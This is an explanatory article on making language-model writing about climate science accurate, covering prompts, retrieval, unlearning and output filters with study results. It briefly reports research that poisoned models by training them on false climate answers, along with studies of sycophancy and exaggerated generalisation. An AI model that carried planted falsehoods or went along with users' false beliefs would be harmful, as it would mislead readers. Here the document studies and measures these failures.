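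Suh and colleagues tested only small models in their main experiments, using the banking conversations from CantTalkAboutThis. Steering also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app don't have.

### Batches that turn generic

People often ask a model for many items at once, such as survey questions, social media posts or examples for training another program. In *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups*, Hashemitaheri and Harris (2025) needed posts on topics that their classifier recognised poorly, such as cravings, tiredness and the side effects of nicotine patches. An expert selected suitable real posts and wrote a prompt from each. For example, a post about going for a walk when a craving hits became a question about ways to manage cravings, "like walking".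 GPT-4 generated several new posts from each prompt.

The expert rewrote the prompt to refocus the new posts when they became generic or left the intended topic, and to ask for more variety when they became too similar. Two annotators then checked every post for relevance, logic, fluency and repetition. When they couldn't settle a disagreement, they passed it to an expert.

The study reports that annotators accepted an average of 87 percent of the posts, but the twelve topics in its table add up to 3,857 of 4,740, or 81 percent. Acceptance varied so widely by topic that a team checking only the easiest one would have badly misjudged the rest. Annotators accepted 983 of 1,000 posts about nicotine replacement working, but only 77 of 248 about tiredness and 57 of 221 about cravings.

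The rejected posts can't be used to calculate how often the text drifted off topic, because some were on-topic but repetitive or illogical. Hashemitaheri and Harris don't report how often the expert rewrote a prompt or how much each rewrite helped. The procedure would still suit the batch of flooding questions. An editor could generate 20 at a time, sort them by the concern they were meant to cover, such as insurance, evacuation or rebuilding, and rewrite the prompt as soon as some of the questions could have been asked by anyone, anywhere.

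## Writing the prompt and supplying sources

The prompt "Write a paragraph on whether warming makes heatwaves worse" doesn't specify what "worse" means, who will read the answer, how certain it should sound, which sources to trust or how long it should be. A writer who has already sorted the claims has made most of these decisions and can include them in the prompt. The table shows this for the heatwave paragraph, one stage at a time.

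| Stage | Text to add to the prompt | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and scope | Explain whether heatwaves on land have become more frequent or more intense since 1950, and why. Leave out safety advice and policy. | Indirect |
| Audience | Write for adults without scientific training, and explain technical terms. | None found |
| Certainty | State as facts that heatwaves have increased and that human emissions are the main cause. For anything else, copy the source's own term or range. When you describe a single study, keep its place, period and past tense. | A small gain from more general wording; none found for these lines |
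| False premise | If the request assumes something false, say what is wrong, give the correct fact and then answer the question. | Good for a longer procedure; none found for this line alone |
| Sources | Use only the passages below, and give the page after each claim. If they don't cover part of the question, say which part. | Good for details, weaker for well-known facts |
| Length | Write one paragraph of 120 to 150 words. | A little, from tests on biographies |

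Anyone who uses such a prompt often can test a line by deleting it and comparing the results on the same questions. Some plausible instructions make the results worse, which is why the table leaves out a plain request for accuracy.

### Subject, audience and length

The evidence for being specific comes from tests of other tasks. Models estimated local temperatures more accurately with place names than from coordinates alone, and they kept to a time period better when each question repeated it. There is less evidence for telling a model what to leave out, but *Sci2Pol* (2025) gives a reason to try. It tests how well models turn research papers into policy briefs, and it found that leading models wrote generic science communication and ignored the type of section they had to write. For instance, they put recommendations into the section that should only describe the problem. Similarly, a paragraph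 about heatwaves could easily end with advice to drink water.

There seems to be no good evidence that naming the audience helps, but it takes only a line, and the model needs some indication of whether to explain a word such as "attribution". The line should describe the reader rather than assign the model a role. In Tamang's test, models exaggerated climate impacts more when told to answer as a climate scientist. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth increased errors in both models they tried it on.

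Models follow length limits only roughly. Bulian and colleagues asked seven models for three to four sentences, and four of them averaged more than that. Shorter texts were slightly more accurate in the biography experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but a tight limit also forces omissions. A paragraph of 150 words can't cover frequency, intensity, causes, regional differences and deaths, so it's usually better to ask a narrower question.

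### Naming the qualities of a good answer

Bulian and colleagues also tried describing a good answer in the prompt. In their basic prompt, they told GPT-4 that it was an expert on climate communication and asked for the short paragraph. In the longer prompt, they added instructions on every dimension of their rubric except correct language. For example, they asked GPT-4 to keep a neutral tone and leave out anything irrelevant, generic or vague. They also asked for "the range of scientific perspectives or the limitations of current knowledge" where scientific uncertainty exists.

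| Dimension | Basic prompt | Longer prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
| Correct language | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |
| Tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| Completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |

No score changed by more than a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Tone and all four measures of scientific content improved, but writing quality fell slightly, even though the prompt asked for clear text for a general audience. Most editors would accept that trade-off, because the writing scores were already above 4 and an awkward sentence is easier to fix than a missing fact.

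The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They tested only GPT-4, in November 2023. GPT-4 also wrote the critiques that the raters read, comparing the answers with descriptions very similar to those in the longer prompt. An answer written to match those descriptions leaves less to criticize, whether or not a climate scientist would find it better.

The sentence about uncertainty is also risky because it applies only "where scientific uncertainty exists", without specifying where that is. A model could wrongly treat it as uncertain whether people are warming the planet and offer a range of perspectives, which would be false balance. The guideline that slanted Grok's explanations was similarly general. The heatwave prompt therefore names the findings to state as facts, although nobody seems to have compared this approach with a general instruction.

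### Asking for accuracy

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested the effect of simply asking a model to avoid errors. Ten models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries.

Two experts then checked whether the conclusions of each text contained a broad claim. A claim counted as broad if it was an unquantified statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a result stated in the present tense, or a recommendation to act. A third researcher repeated the coding for 100 texts without knowing who or what had written them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

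One of the abstracts, on climate, reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT extended this finding from the participants in one experiment to people in general, writing in its summary that disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".

The researchers compared a plain request for a summary with two others. One used the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had worked well in earlier research on other tasks. The other included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table covers the six models that received all three prompts and shows how many of their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

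| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Overall, the accuracy instruction multiplied the odds of a broad claim by 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.11 to 3.26. Because this factor applies to odds rather than probabilities, it would raise a 50 percent chance to about 66 percent, not 95 percent. The result only just met the researchers' standard for significance, but some individual changes were large, especially for DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the six models to improve, and its drop from 31 to 24 could be chance. The step-by-step phrase made no significant difference overall.

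Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, which makes the thought harder to avoid. They haven't tested this, and they warn against treating models as if they had human minds.

Other explanations address why models broaden claims at all, but not why asking for accuracy would make them do it more. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee says models may pick up the tendency from the texts they learn from, since human experts generalise too. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer ones that sound widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds that training models to trust scientific sources could lead them to overrate what those sources claim.

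Another possible explanation is the scoring, which counted a summary as broad if it contained a single broad claim. If the accuracy instruction led models to write longer or more detailed summaries, they had more chances to include one.

A broad claim can also be true. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source and didn't check whether the broader claim was true. "Heatwaves are becoming more frequent" is an unquantified claim in the present tense, and it's correct because decades of records from most of the world's land support it. The same kind of sentence is a problem when a model writes it from evidence that covers only one summer in one city.

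That is why the heatwave prompt includes an instruction to keep the place, period and past tense of a single study. A writer can check whether a draft has followed this instruction, whereas "be accurate" doesn't specify what the model should do. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense but didn't test a prompt with that instruction. Bulian and colleagues' longer prompt included a request for factual accuracy, and accuracy scores rose slightly, so such a request isn't always harmful. But it was one of many instructions, and the model was answering questions rather than summarising.

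The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, had a larger effect than any of the prompt wording. At 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, the odds of a broad claim were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. Many chat apps hide this setting, but people who use a model through a programming interface can often change it.

The models in this study are now out of date, and the newer ones among them generally did worse than the older ones. Human experts who wrote short summaries of the same medical articles did much better. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

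### When the user believes something false

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model not to go along with the user reduces sycophancy. Three Chinese models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real searches. In one version of the prompt, the user stated a belief about the answer. Another version added an instruction to "not accommodate the user's view" unless the statement was true, and explained when to choose each answer.

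The table shows what the added instructions did when the user's belief was wrong.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 51.7% → 54.4% | 26.8% → 26.0% | 21.5% → 19.6% |
| Qwen | On | 56.1% → 63.3% | 41.4% → 33.5% | 2.5% → 3.2% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 47.4% → 47.3% | 22.1% → 15.8% | 30.5% → 36.9% |
| DeepSeek | On | 54.8% → 51.6% | 26.9% → 22.8% | 18.3% → 25.6% |
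| Doubao | Off | 42.1% → 37.8% | 21.6% → 12.3% | 36.3% → 50.0% |
| Doubao | On | 63.0% → 58.5% | 31.1% → 31.5% | 5.9% → 10.0% |

Wrong answers became less common in five of the six rows, but only Qwen gave more correct ones. DeepSeek and Doubao mostly gave more "uncertain" answers instead. With its reasoning off, Doubao gave 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but 4 fewer correct ones. If a reader asks whether people are warming the planet, "uncertain" is a better answer than "no", but it is still misleading.

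Besides telling the model not to accommodate the user, the new prompt defined "uncertain" as the answer to give when confidence is insufficient, the question is ambiguous or reliable information is lacking. The other prompts did not define it, so the definition alone could have drawn more answers into that category. A third prompt with the definitions but without the instruction about accommodating the user would have separated the two effects.

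When the user was right, the warning lowered accuracy in all six settings, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. For Qwen with reasoning on, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points when the user was wrong and lowered it by 6.6 when the user was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if nearly half of users' stated beliefs were wrong. Users may be wrong that often with a chatbot that mainly answers climate myths, but probably not with one that helps students revise.

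In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) specified more carefully what the model should do with a false belief. Their procedure, DEDUCE, has three steps, shown here with the invented question "Why have heatwaves become rarer since 1950?"

1. *Detect.* The model splits the question into separate claims and checks whether each is true and whether any contradict one another. It notes that heatwaves have become more common, not rarer.
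2. *Devise.* It drafts a plan for the reply. A second prompt has the model look for gaps and overcorrections in the plan, and a third settles any disagreement.
3. *Correct.* It points out the error, gives the right fact with a reason and answers the question on that basis, in this case by explaining why heatwaves have increased.

The table shows results for the prompt-only version on questions with false or contradictory premises. A correction counts as right only if the reply also contains the answer to the question.

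| Model | Right answers | Misled by the premise | Most errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% → 61% | 52% → 18% | 43% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% → 70% | 57% → 11% | 36% → 79% |
| Gemma3-12B | 24% → 58% | 72% → 20% | 26% → 64% |

Here the errors turned into correct answers rather than uncertain ones. Planning the reply mattered more than writing out the diagnosis. Without the planning step, Llama still corrected 70 percent of the false premises but answered only 45 percent of the questions correctly.

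These were small models with plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o-mini rose from 65 to 83 percent with DEDUCE, and DeepSeek-V3 from 70 to 85 percent. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 84 percent with only solved examples added to the prompt, so a strong model may not need the full procedure. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less, and it made Llama worse on another set of false-premise questions, probably because the model reasoned from the false premise.

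The main tests used misleading questions, so they don't measure how often DEDUCE "corrects" a true premise. DEDUCE also relies on the model's own knowledge to spot the error, which should work for heatwave trends but not for an invented figure about last week's flood. The line in the heatwave prompt uses only DEDUCE's last step. A writer who expects many false premises could add one or two solved examples, including one where the premise is correct and needs no correction.

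### Giving the model something to write from

None of these instructions supplies a fact that the model lacks. Retrieval does, by searching chosen documents and placing the most relevant passages in the prompt. Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *chatClimate*, built an early climate chatbot this way from GPT-4 and the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts the text from the reports and cuts it into short chunks, keeping the report and page for each.
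2. An embedding model turns every chunk into a long list of numbers, which goes into a database.
3. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length.
4. The program compares the question, q, with each chunk, d, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.
5. It places the text of the five highest-scoring chunks above the question, and GPT-4 writes an answer with page references.

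The score in the fourth step is called a dot product:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

For the heatwave paragraph, a useful chunk would be the IPCC's estimate that a hot extreme expected about once a decade in the late 19th century occurred about 2.8 times a decade after 1°C of warming. A model given this sentence only has to reword it. But the model receives only the five chunks, so a caveat on the next page of the report would be left out.

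Vaghefi and colleagues compared three versions on 13 questions. Plain GPT-4 received no IPCC passages. The standalone version could use only the passages and had to answer "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. The hybrid could add GPT-4's own knowledge but had to label the source of each part. The team, which included IPCC authors, judged the hybrid the most accurate overall. Asked whether limiting warming to 1.5°C was still possible, for example, both versions with passages gave specific emission cuts, while plain GPT-4 answered in general terms. The test was small and run by the people who built the system, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

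One of its questions still shows that telling a model to use only the supplied sources prevents some errors but leaves some questions unanswered, a tradeoff every such system faces. When asked whether glaciers will melt in Scotland, the hybrid replied that this was very likely, although Scotland has had no glaciers for thousands of years. The standalone version said that it didn't have enough information, which was unhelpful but not false. The hybrid did label the part about Scotland as its own knowledge, so an editor who checked only the parts with that label would have found the mistake.

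The heatwave prompt uses "only" because the text is for publication and a writer can fill the gaps. A public chatbot might do better with the hybrid approach.

### What better sources changed

*Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from one library to several. Its system, Climinator, splits a claim into parts and sends it to several "advocates", each searching its own library. One library holds the IPCC reports, another publications by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and two hold climate research papers. A "mediator" model combines the verdicts and generates further questions if they conflict. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models*.

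The preprint compares Climinator's verdicts with those of the scientists at Climate Feedback, a website that assesses climate claims in the media. The table gives the number of matching verdicts for 170 claims. The scientists' detailed verdicts have seven grades, such as "mostly accurate" and "imprecise".

| System | Matches, correct or incorrect | Matches, seven grades | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
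| Climinator with four libraries | 165 | 107 | 0 |
| IPCC reports only | 156 | 101 | 7 |
| WMO publications only | 117 | 69 | 43 |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 160 | 83 | 3 |

Retrieval hardly helped with the simple verdicts. GPT-4 alone matched 160 of them, only 5 fewer than Climinator, though its training data may have included some of Climate Feedback's published verdicts. Retrieval helped much more with the seven grades, where Climinator matched 24 more than GPT-4 alone. This fits the earlier result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which restored far more of the IPCC's confidence levels with web search than from memory. Models can already state without sources that people are warming the planet, but sources help them give the amount and speed of change and the level of certainty.

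The IPCC library alone accounts for most of the improvement on the seven grades. Debate between the advocates can't account for any of it, because they settled all 170 claims in the first round and never debated. Leippold and colleagues report that the verdicts still moved towards the scientific consensus when they added an advocate that argued for climate denial. Climinator still missed 63 of the 170 detailed grades, though two scientists might not always agree on these either.

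Newer systems put more work into the search. *ClimateCheck 2026* describes a competition in checking climate claims against research, held in January and February 2026, with eight entries on its leaderboard. Some entries searched first with embeddings, then re-ranked the results with a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the claim and each passage together. The entries were hard to rank because people had labelled only some of the relevant studies. Under the usual measures, a system could lose points for finding a good study that nobody had labelled. The organisers also found that some kinds of disinformation are harder to verify than others. For instance, no passage in an IPCC report obviously addresses the claim that scientists invented warming for the money.

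### How retrieval goes wrong

Embeddings are better at matching subjects than at telling two similar statements apart. The IPCC passage with the figure of 2.8 hot extremes a decade also gives a figure of 5.6, for a world that has warmed by 2°C. The wording around the two figures is nearly identical, so a search could easily return the wrong one, and the model might present a projection as today's climate in a fluent answer with a real page reference. Naming the period in the question helps both the search and the model. Fetching more passages can also help, though it brings in more similar passages that don't answer the question. With 15 chunks instead of 5, ChatClimate gave a fuller answer about the regions that climate change affects most.

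Sometimes the source collection doesn't contain the right passage. The WMO advocate in Climinator had the smallest collection and reached no verdict on a quarter of the claims. That is safer than requiring a verdict, because a model that must give one may build an answer from whatever passages the search returned.

A current report can also contain outdated figures. Answers from all three versions of ChatClimate put 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052, a range from a 2018 IPCC special report. The Sixth Assessment Report moved the central estimate to the early 2030s in nearly all of its scenarios, but it also quotes the old range to explain the change, so a search can find it in the newer document. The Sixth Assessment is itself ageing, because its figure of 2.8 assumes 1°C of warming and the world has warmed further since. Each chunk should therefore be labelled with the year of its evidence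 as well as the year of the report, and the answer should include the year of the evidence.

Even with the right passage, a model may claim more than the passage supports. In 2020 *The Guardian* reported that the Amazon was near a tipping point from rainforest to savannah. Climate Feedback called this imprecise because the underlying study was about the forest's resilience and didn't suggest the change was so close. Climinator found plenty of support for the general risk and rated the claim "mostly accurate". When the researchers entered a longer version of the claim with a figure of 40 percent, the system noted that its evidence didn't fully support the number but kept the same verdict.

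Readers are unlikely to catch this, because a reference to a real report looks like proof. An editor has to open the cited page and compare its sentence with the one in the draft, checking the place, the period, the group of people and the degree of certainty. Saving the retrieved passages with every draft helps trace errors. If the passage is wrong, the search or the library needs fixing, but if only the sentence is wrong, the problem is in the prompt or the model.

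Someone also has to decide which sources go into the library. A system that searches the open web can retrieve a polished false report as easily as a true one, and the tests with fabricated evidence showed that models give considerable weight to documents that look authoritative. For a settled subject such as the heatwave trend, a few sources, each dated and read by a person, are safer than a large unchecked collection.

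### Changing the model instead

Organisations that run an open model can also retrain it. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, while unlearning trains it to be less likely to produce chosen false statements. Michael Fore and colleagues compared both methods with retrieval in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024). They used climate questions with true and false answers, and poisoned some models by training them on the false answers.

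Poisoning did not necessarily reduce a model's accuracy on other subjects, so a general test could miss it. Unlearning could be effective against nuanced, conceptual claims, which was mildly surprising because earlier studies had found it ineffective at removing private information from models.

Unlearning may suit a model that keeps repeating the same myth whatever the prompt contains. It is a poor way to keep figures current, because removing a false statement doesn't supply the latest number, and each round of training requires new tests for side effects. With retrieval, an editor can replace an old report in minutes. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app can't make the model unlearn anything, but they can paste the relevant page into the prompt.

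## Filtering the output: what it catches and what it costs

Even a model with a good prompt and the right sources makes mistakes. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests models on summarizing documents they are given. Even the newest models of four big developers (Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) hallucinated there, at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. A filter checks the model's draft, then accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for repair.

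### Five checks, cheapest first

Running the checks that take the least work first leaves fewer drafts for those that take more. The last column uses the three invented bad answers about heatwaves: the false one ("rarer"), the overcautious one ("may have played some part") and the one about closing the blinds.

| Check | What it compares | Drift it can detect | Bad answers likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
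| Rules | Length, stock refusals, numbers | Missing answers, some wrong numbers | All three |
| Relevance check | The draft and the request | Topic drift | The false and the overcautious one |
| Claim check | Each claim and a source | Factual drift | The overcautious one and the one about blinds |
| Stance check | Stance and certainty, and the answer key | Framing drift | The one about blinds |
| Human reader | The draft, the request and the sources | All three kinds | Whatever the reader doesn't know or overlooks |

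Rule-based filters take almost no effort or compute. A few lines of code can reject a draft that is empty, stops mid-sentence, runs to twice the requested length or contains "I can't help with that".

Hobbs and Hinson's checker includes a simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In their test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. It would be safer to have such a rule highlight the number for a reader than reject the draft.

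### Is the draft about the question?

Models seem to be good at judging whether a text is about a broad subject. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) used GPT-4 to filter 10,435 Reddit posts from a keyword search, and GPT-4 kept 3,789 as relevant. Its labels matched a human coder's on 93.3 percent of a sample of 150 posts (kappa 0.847).

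The sample doesn't look typical of the posts, though. GPT-4 labelled two thirds of the sample relevant but only 36 percent of all the candidate posts, and chance alone would hardly ever produce such a gap in a random sample of 150. So agreement on the full set could be higher or lower. The task was also easier than checking whether a draft answers its question, because GPT-4 only had to decide whether a post was about AI in schools.

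Off-topic detectors come closer to this because they compare two texts. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o write system prompts for imaginary chatbots and user messages that were on or off each chatbot's topic. They then tested several detectors on 17,201 pairs of system prompts and user messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were off-topic.

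| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on similar pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions only | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Embedding similarity to six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Embedding similarity with a cut-off | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The trained model processed 1,919 pairs a minute on a modest graphics card, so it could check 1,000 drafts in about half a minute. The similarity cut-off missed more than half of the off-topic messages.

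These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work on climate drafts. The detectors checked users' prompts, not models' answers, so to screen drafts an editor would have to pair each request with its draft, retrain the detector and test it again. Many of the off-topic messages were also easy to spot, such as a request for a computer program. When Chua and colleagues tried the trained model on malicious prompts from another benchmark, its recall fell to 0.68.

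Precision also depends on how common off-topic texts are. The generated dataset was balanced between on-topic and off-topic messages, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are off-topic, the same detector would flag nearly all 10 and about 10 on-topic ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

### Classifiers for climate myths

Some filters check text for familiar climate myths without consulting a source. *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight* (Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) is the main test of these filters. It used CARDS, a collection of about 28,900 paragraphs from 53 websites that are sceptical about climate change. Experts had labelled each paragraph with one of 27 contrarian claims or with "no claim". The claims fall into five groups: warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, its effects aren't bad,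 solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of the paragraphs cost the researchers $106.65. They then tested it on 2,904 others, along with RoBERTa, a small model that the creators of CARDS had trained on the same collection, and general models that received only instructions. The scores are averages over the groups of claims, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

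| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa, trained on CARDS | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Best open model (Mistral 7B) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o had higher recall than the fine-tuned model and trailed it only because more of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. An editor who would rather reread some good paragraphs than publish a myth might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

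The poor results for open models are weak evidence about open models in general. Allaham and colleagues had limited computing power and tested only small models, with a shorter prompt. They also replaced unusable replies with random labels. In Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models*, the misinformation researcher Hannah Metzler called the outcome obvious for this reason.

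The researchers then tested both trained models on 914 paragraphs that had circulated on Facebook and X in 2022, all from low-credibility websites. Two experts also labelled them. Judging by the published scores, the fine-tuned model missed about 7 percent of the paragraphs with a contrarian claim and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the rest, while RoBERTa missed about 35 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent.

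The 7 percent miss rate is probably too low an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers drew half of the sample from paragraphs that the fine-tuned model had already flagged. About 6 percent of the paragraphs it labelled "no claim" contained a contrarian claim. If it flagged only a tenth of a larger collection, with the same error rates, it would miss more than a third of the contrarian claims.

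Nobody seems to have repeated this test with the models of 2026. The closest test is part of *ClimateCheck 2026*, in which teams assigned CARDS labels to claims from social media. On the 172 claims in the test set, the organisers' fine-tuned model scored an F1 of 0.514, and another team's trained models scored 0.597. GPT-5.1 scored 0.583 with instructions only, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was also not trained on the labelled claims, scored highest at 0.625. Training on labelled claims therefore no longer guaranteed an advantage, although Qwen's lengthy reasoning used roughly 25 times as much energy as a simple prompt. The scores are lower than in the 2025 study because the teams had to name the exact claim rather than one of five groups.

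These classifiers learned from text that people wrote to cast doubt on climate science. A model's draft usually reads more like a credible source, and Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might not separate true from false statements in such sources. Many errors in these drafts also match none of the 27 claims. An invented death toll or a study that doesn't exist would probably pass, so a myth classifier can supplement a claim check but can't replace it.

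### Comparing claims with sources

Hobbs and Hinson's checker combines the judgments of up to three commercial models. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from news summaries, meeting notes, answers to questions and other texts. People had labelled each claim according to whether a given document supports it. The checker's balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates in the table, was 79.5 percent, level with the best published system.

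| | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| One of its models alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |

The combination caught more bad claims but also rejected more good ones. Both authors founded the company that sells the checker, but they have released its verdicts so that others can check the score. The collection is not specifically about climate.

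Even the best checkers have too many false alarms to reject whole drafts automatically. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, all supported. If each has an 18.1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance that the checker flags at least one is

1 − 0.819¹⁰ = 0.86

The figure is still 68 percent with the single model. A claim check is therefore much more useful for marking sentences that an editor should compare with the source. The check can also save some work. When two of Hobbs and Hinson's cheaper models both confidently found a claim supported, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims.

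A judge that has no sources does worse. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models whether scientific claims were true. By majority vote, the models accepted 21 percent of the false claims and only 60 percent of the true ones. The same models then rechecked the accepted claims against passages from a simple keyword search, and this time accepted only about 2 percent of the false claims but also only about 30 percent of the true ones. When a search often fails to find the right passage, the filter rejects a lot of accurate text.

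Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system that checks claims in research papers, reports that a more lenient setting raised coverage from 77.6 to 84.7 percent but also raised the rate of false support from 6.8 to 10.4 percent.

Filters can also wrongly report that research supports a climate claim. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, when an abstract didn't contain enough information to judge a claim, three systems still labelled it as supporting the claim 27 to 48 percent of the time. One of them also labelled 39 percent of refuting abstracts as supporting. A "supported" verdict is therefore safer if the filter has to quote the sentence it relied on, so that an editor can check it.

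### Stance, certainty and the human reader

There is less evidence for stance checks, partly because people disagree about framing. Gaba and De Cristofaro also had two people label 100 Reddit posts for frames and emotions, such as whether a post presents AI as harmful to learning. The average kappa between the two people was only 0.42. GPT-4's kappa was 0.61 with one of them and 0.48 with the other, so it agreed with each person at least as closely as they agreed with each other.

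A filter can check specific wording more easily than it can judge whether a whole text is balanced. If the answer key lists the human cause of warming as settled, the filter can look for "may", "possibly" or "some scientists" near that finding. If the IPCC calls a finding "likely", the filter can look for that word.

Human readers are the most expensive check and can detect every kind of drift, but even the qualified raters in Bulian and colleagues' test missed many of the planted problems. False alarms make this worse because, as Hobbs and Hinson point out, they use up experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

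### What one filter leaves behind

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. A filter catches 80 percent of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Good | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejected | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Accepted | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

The filter reduces the share of faulty drafts from 10 to 2.3 percent, but it also rejects 45 good drafts, which make up more than a third of all rejections.

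The same filter is less worthwhile when faults are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts are faulty, it removes 8 of them and about 50 good ones, so 86 percent of the rejected drafts are good. A better prompt therefore makes each rejection less likely to be correct, because it reduces the number of faults.

### Why a second filter may add little

A second filter with the same recall and false-alarm rate, applied to the 875 accepted drafts, would leave 4 of the 20 faulty drafts if its errors were independent of the first filter's, but all 20 if it missed the same ones as the first. In the second case, it could also reject another 43 good drafts, which would raise the share of faulty drafts from 2.3 to 2.4 percent.

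Real filters fall between these extremes. If each filter misses a share m of the faulty drafts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If m is 0.2, this leaves 4 + 16ρ of 100 faulty drafts. The table shows the result for correlations from two studies.

| Pair of filters | ρ | Faulty drafts left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 5 |
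| Two small open models | 0.21 | 7 |
| Two small models judging science claims without sources | 0.32 | 9 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 13 |
| Identical | 1 | 20 |

The science figure comes from Zhou and Lin, who measured how often models accept the same false claims. The other three figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers, so these figures are only a rough guide to missed errors in climate drafts.

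In Hossain and colleagues' main test, ten judges (five small models with two prompts each) provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' test, however, choosing judges from different companies didn't help.

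Using a different type of model does not necessarily help either. "Decision models" answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text, which makes them cheap to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that they tended to make the same mistakes as language models, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, a majority vote of the systems that labelled myths got 84.3 percent of the claims exactly right, while the best single system got 85.5 percent.

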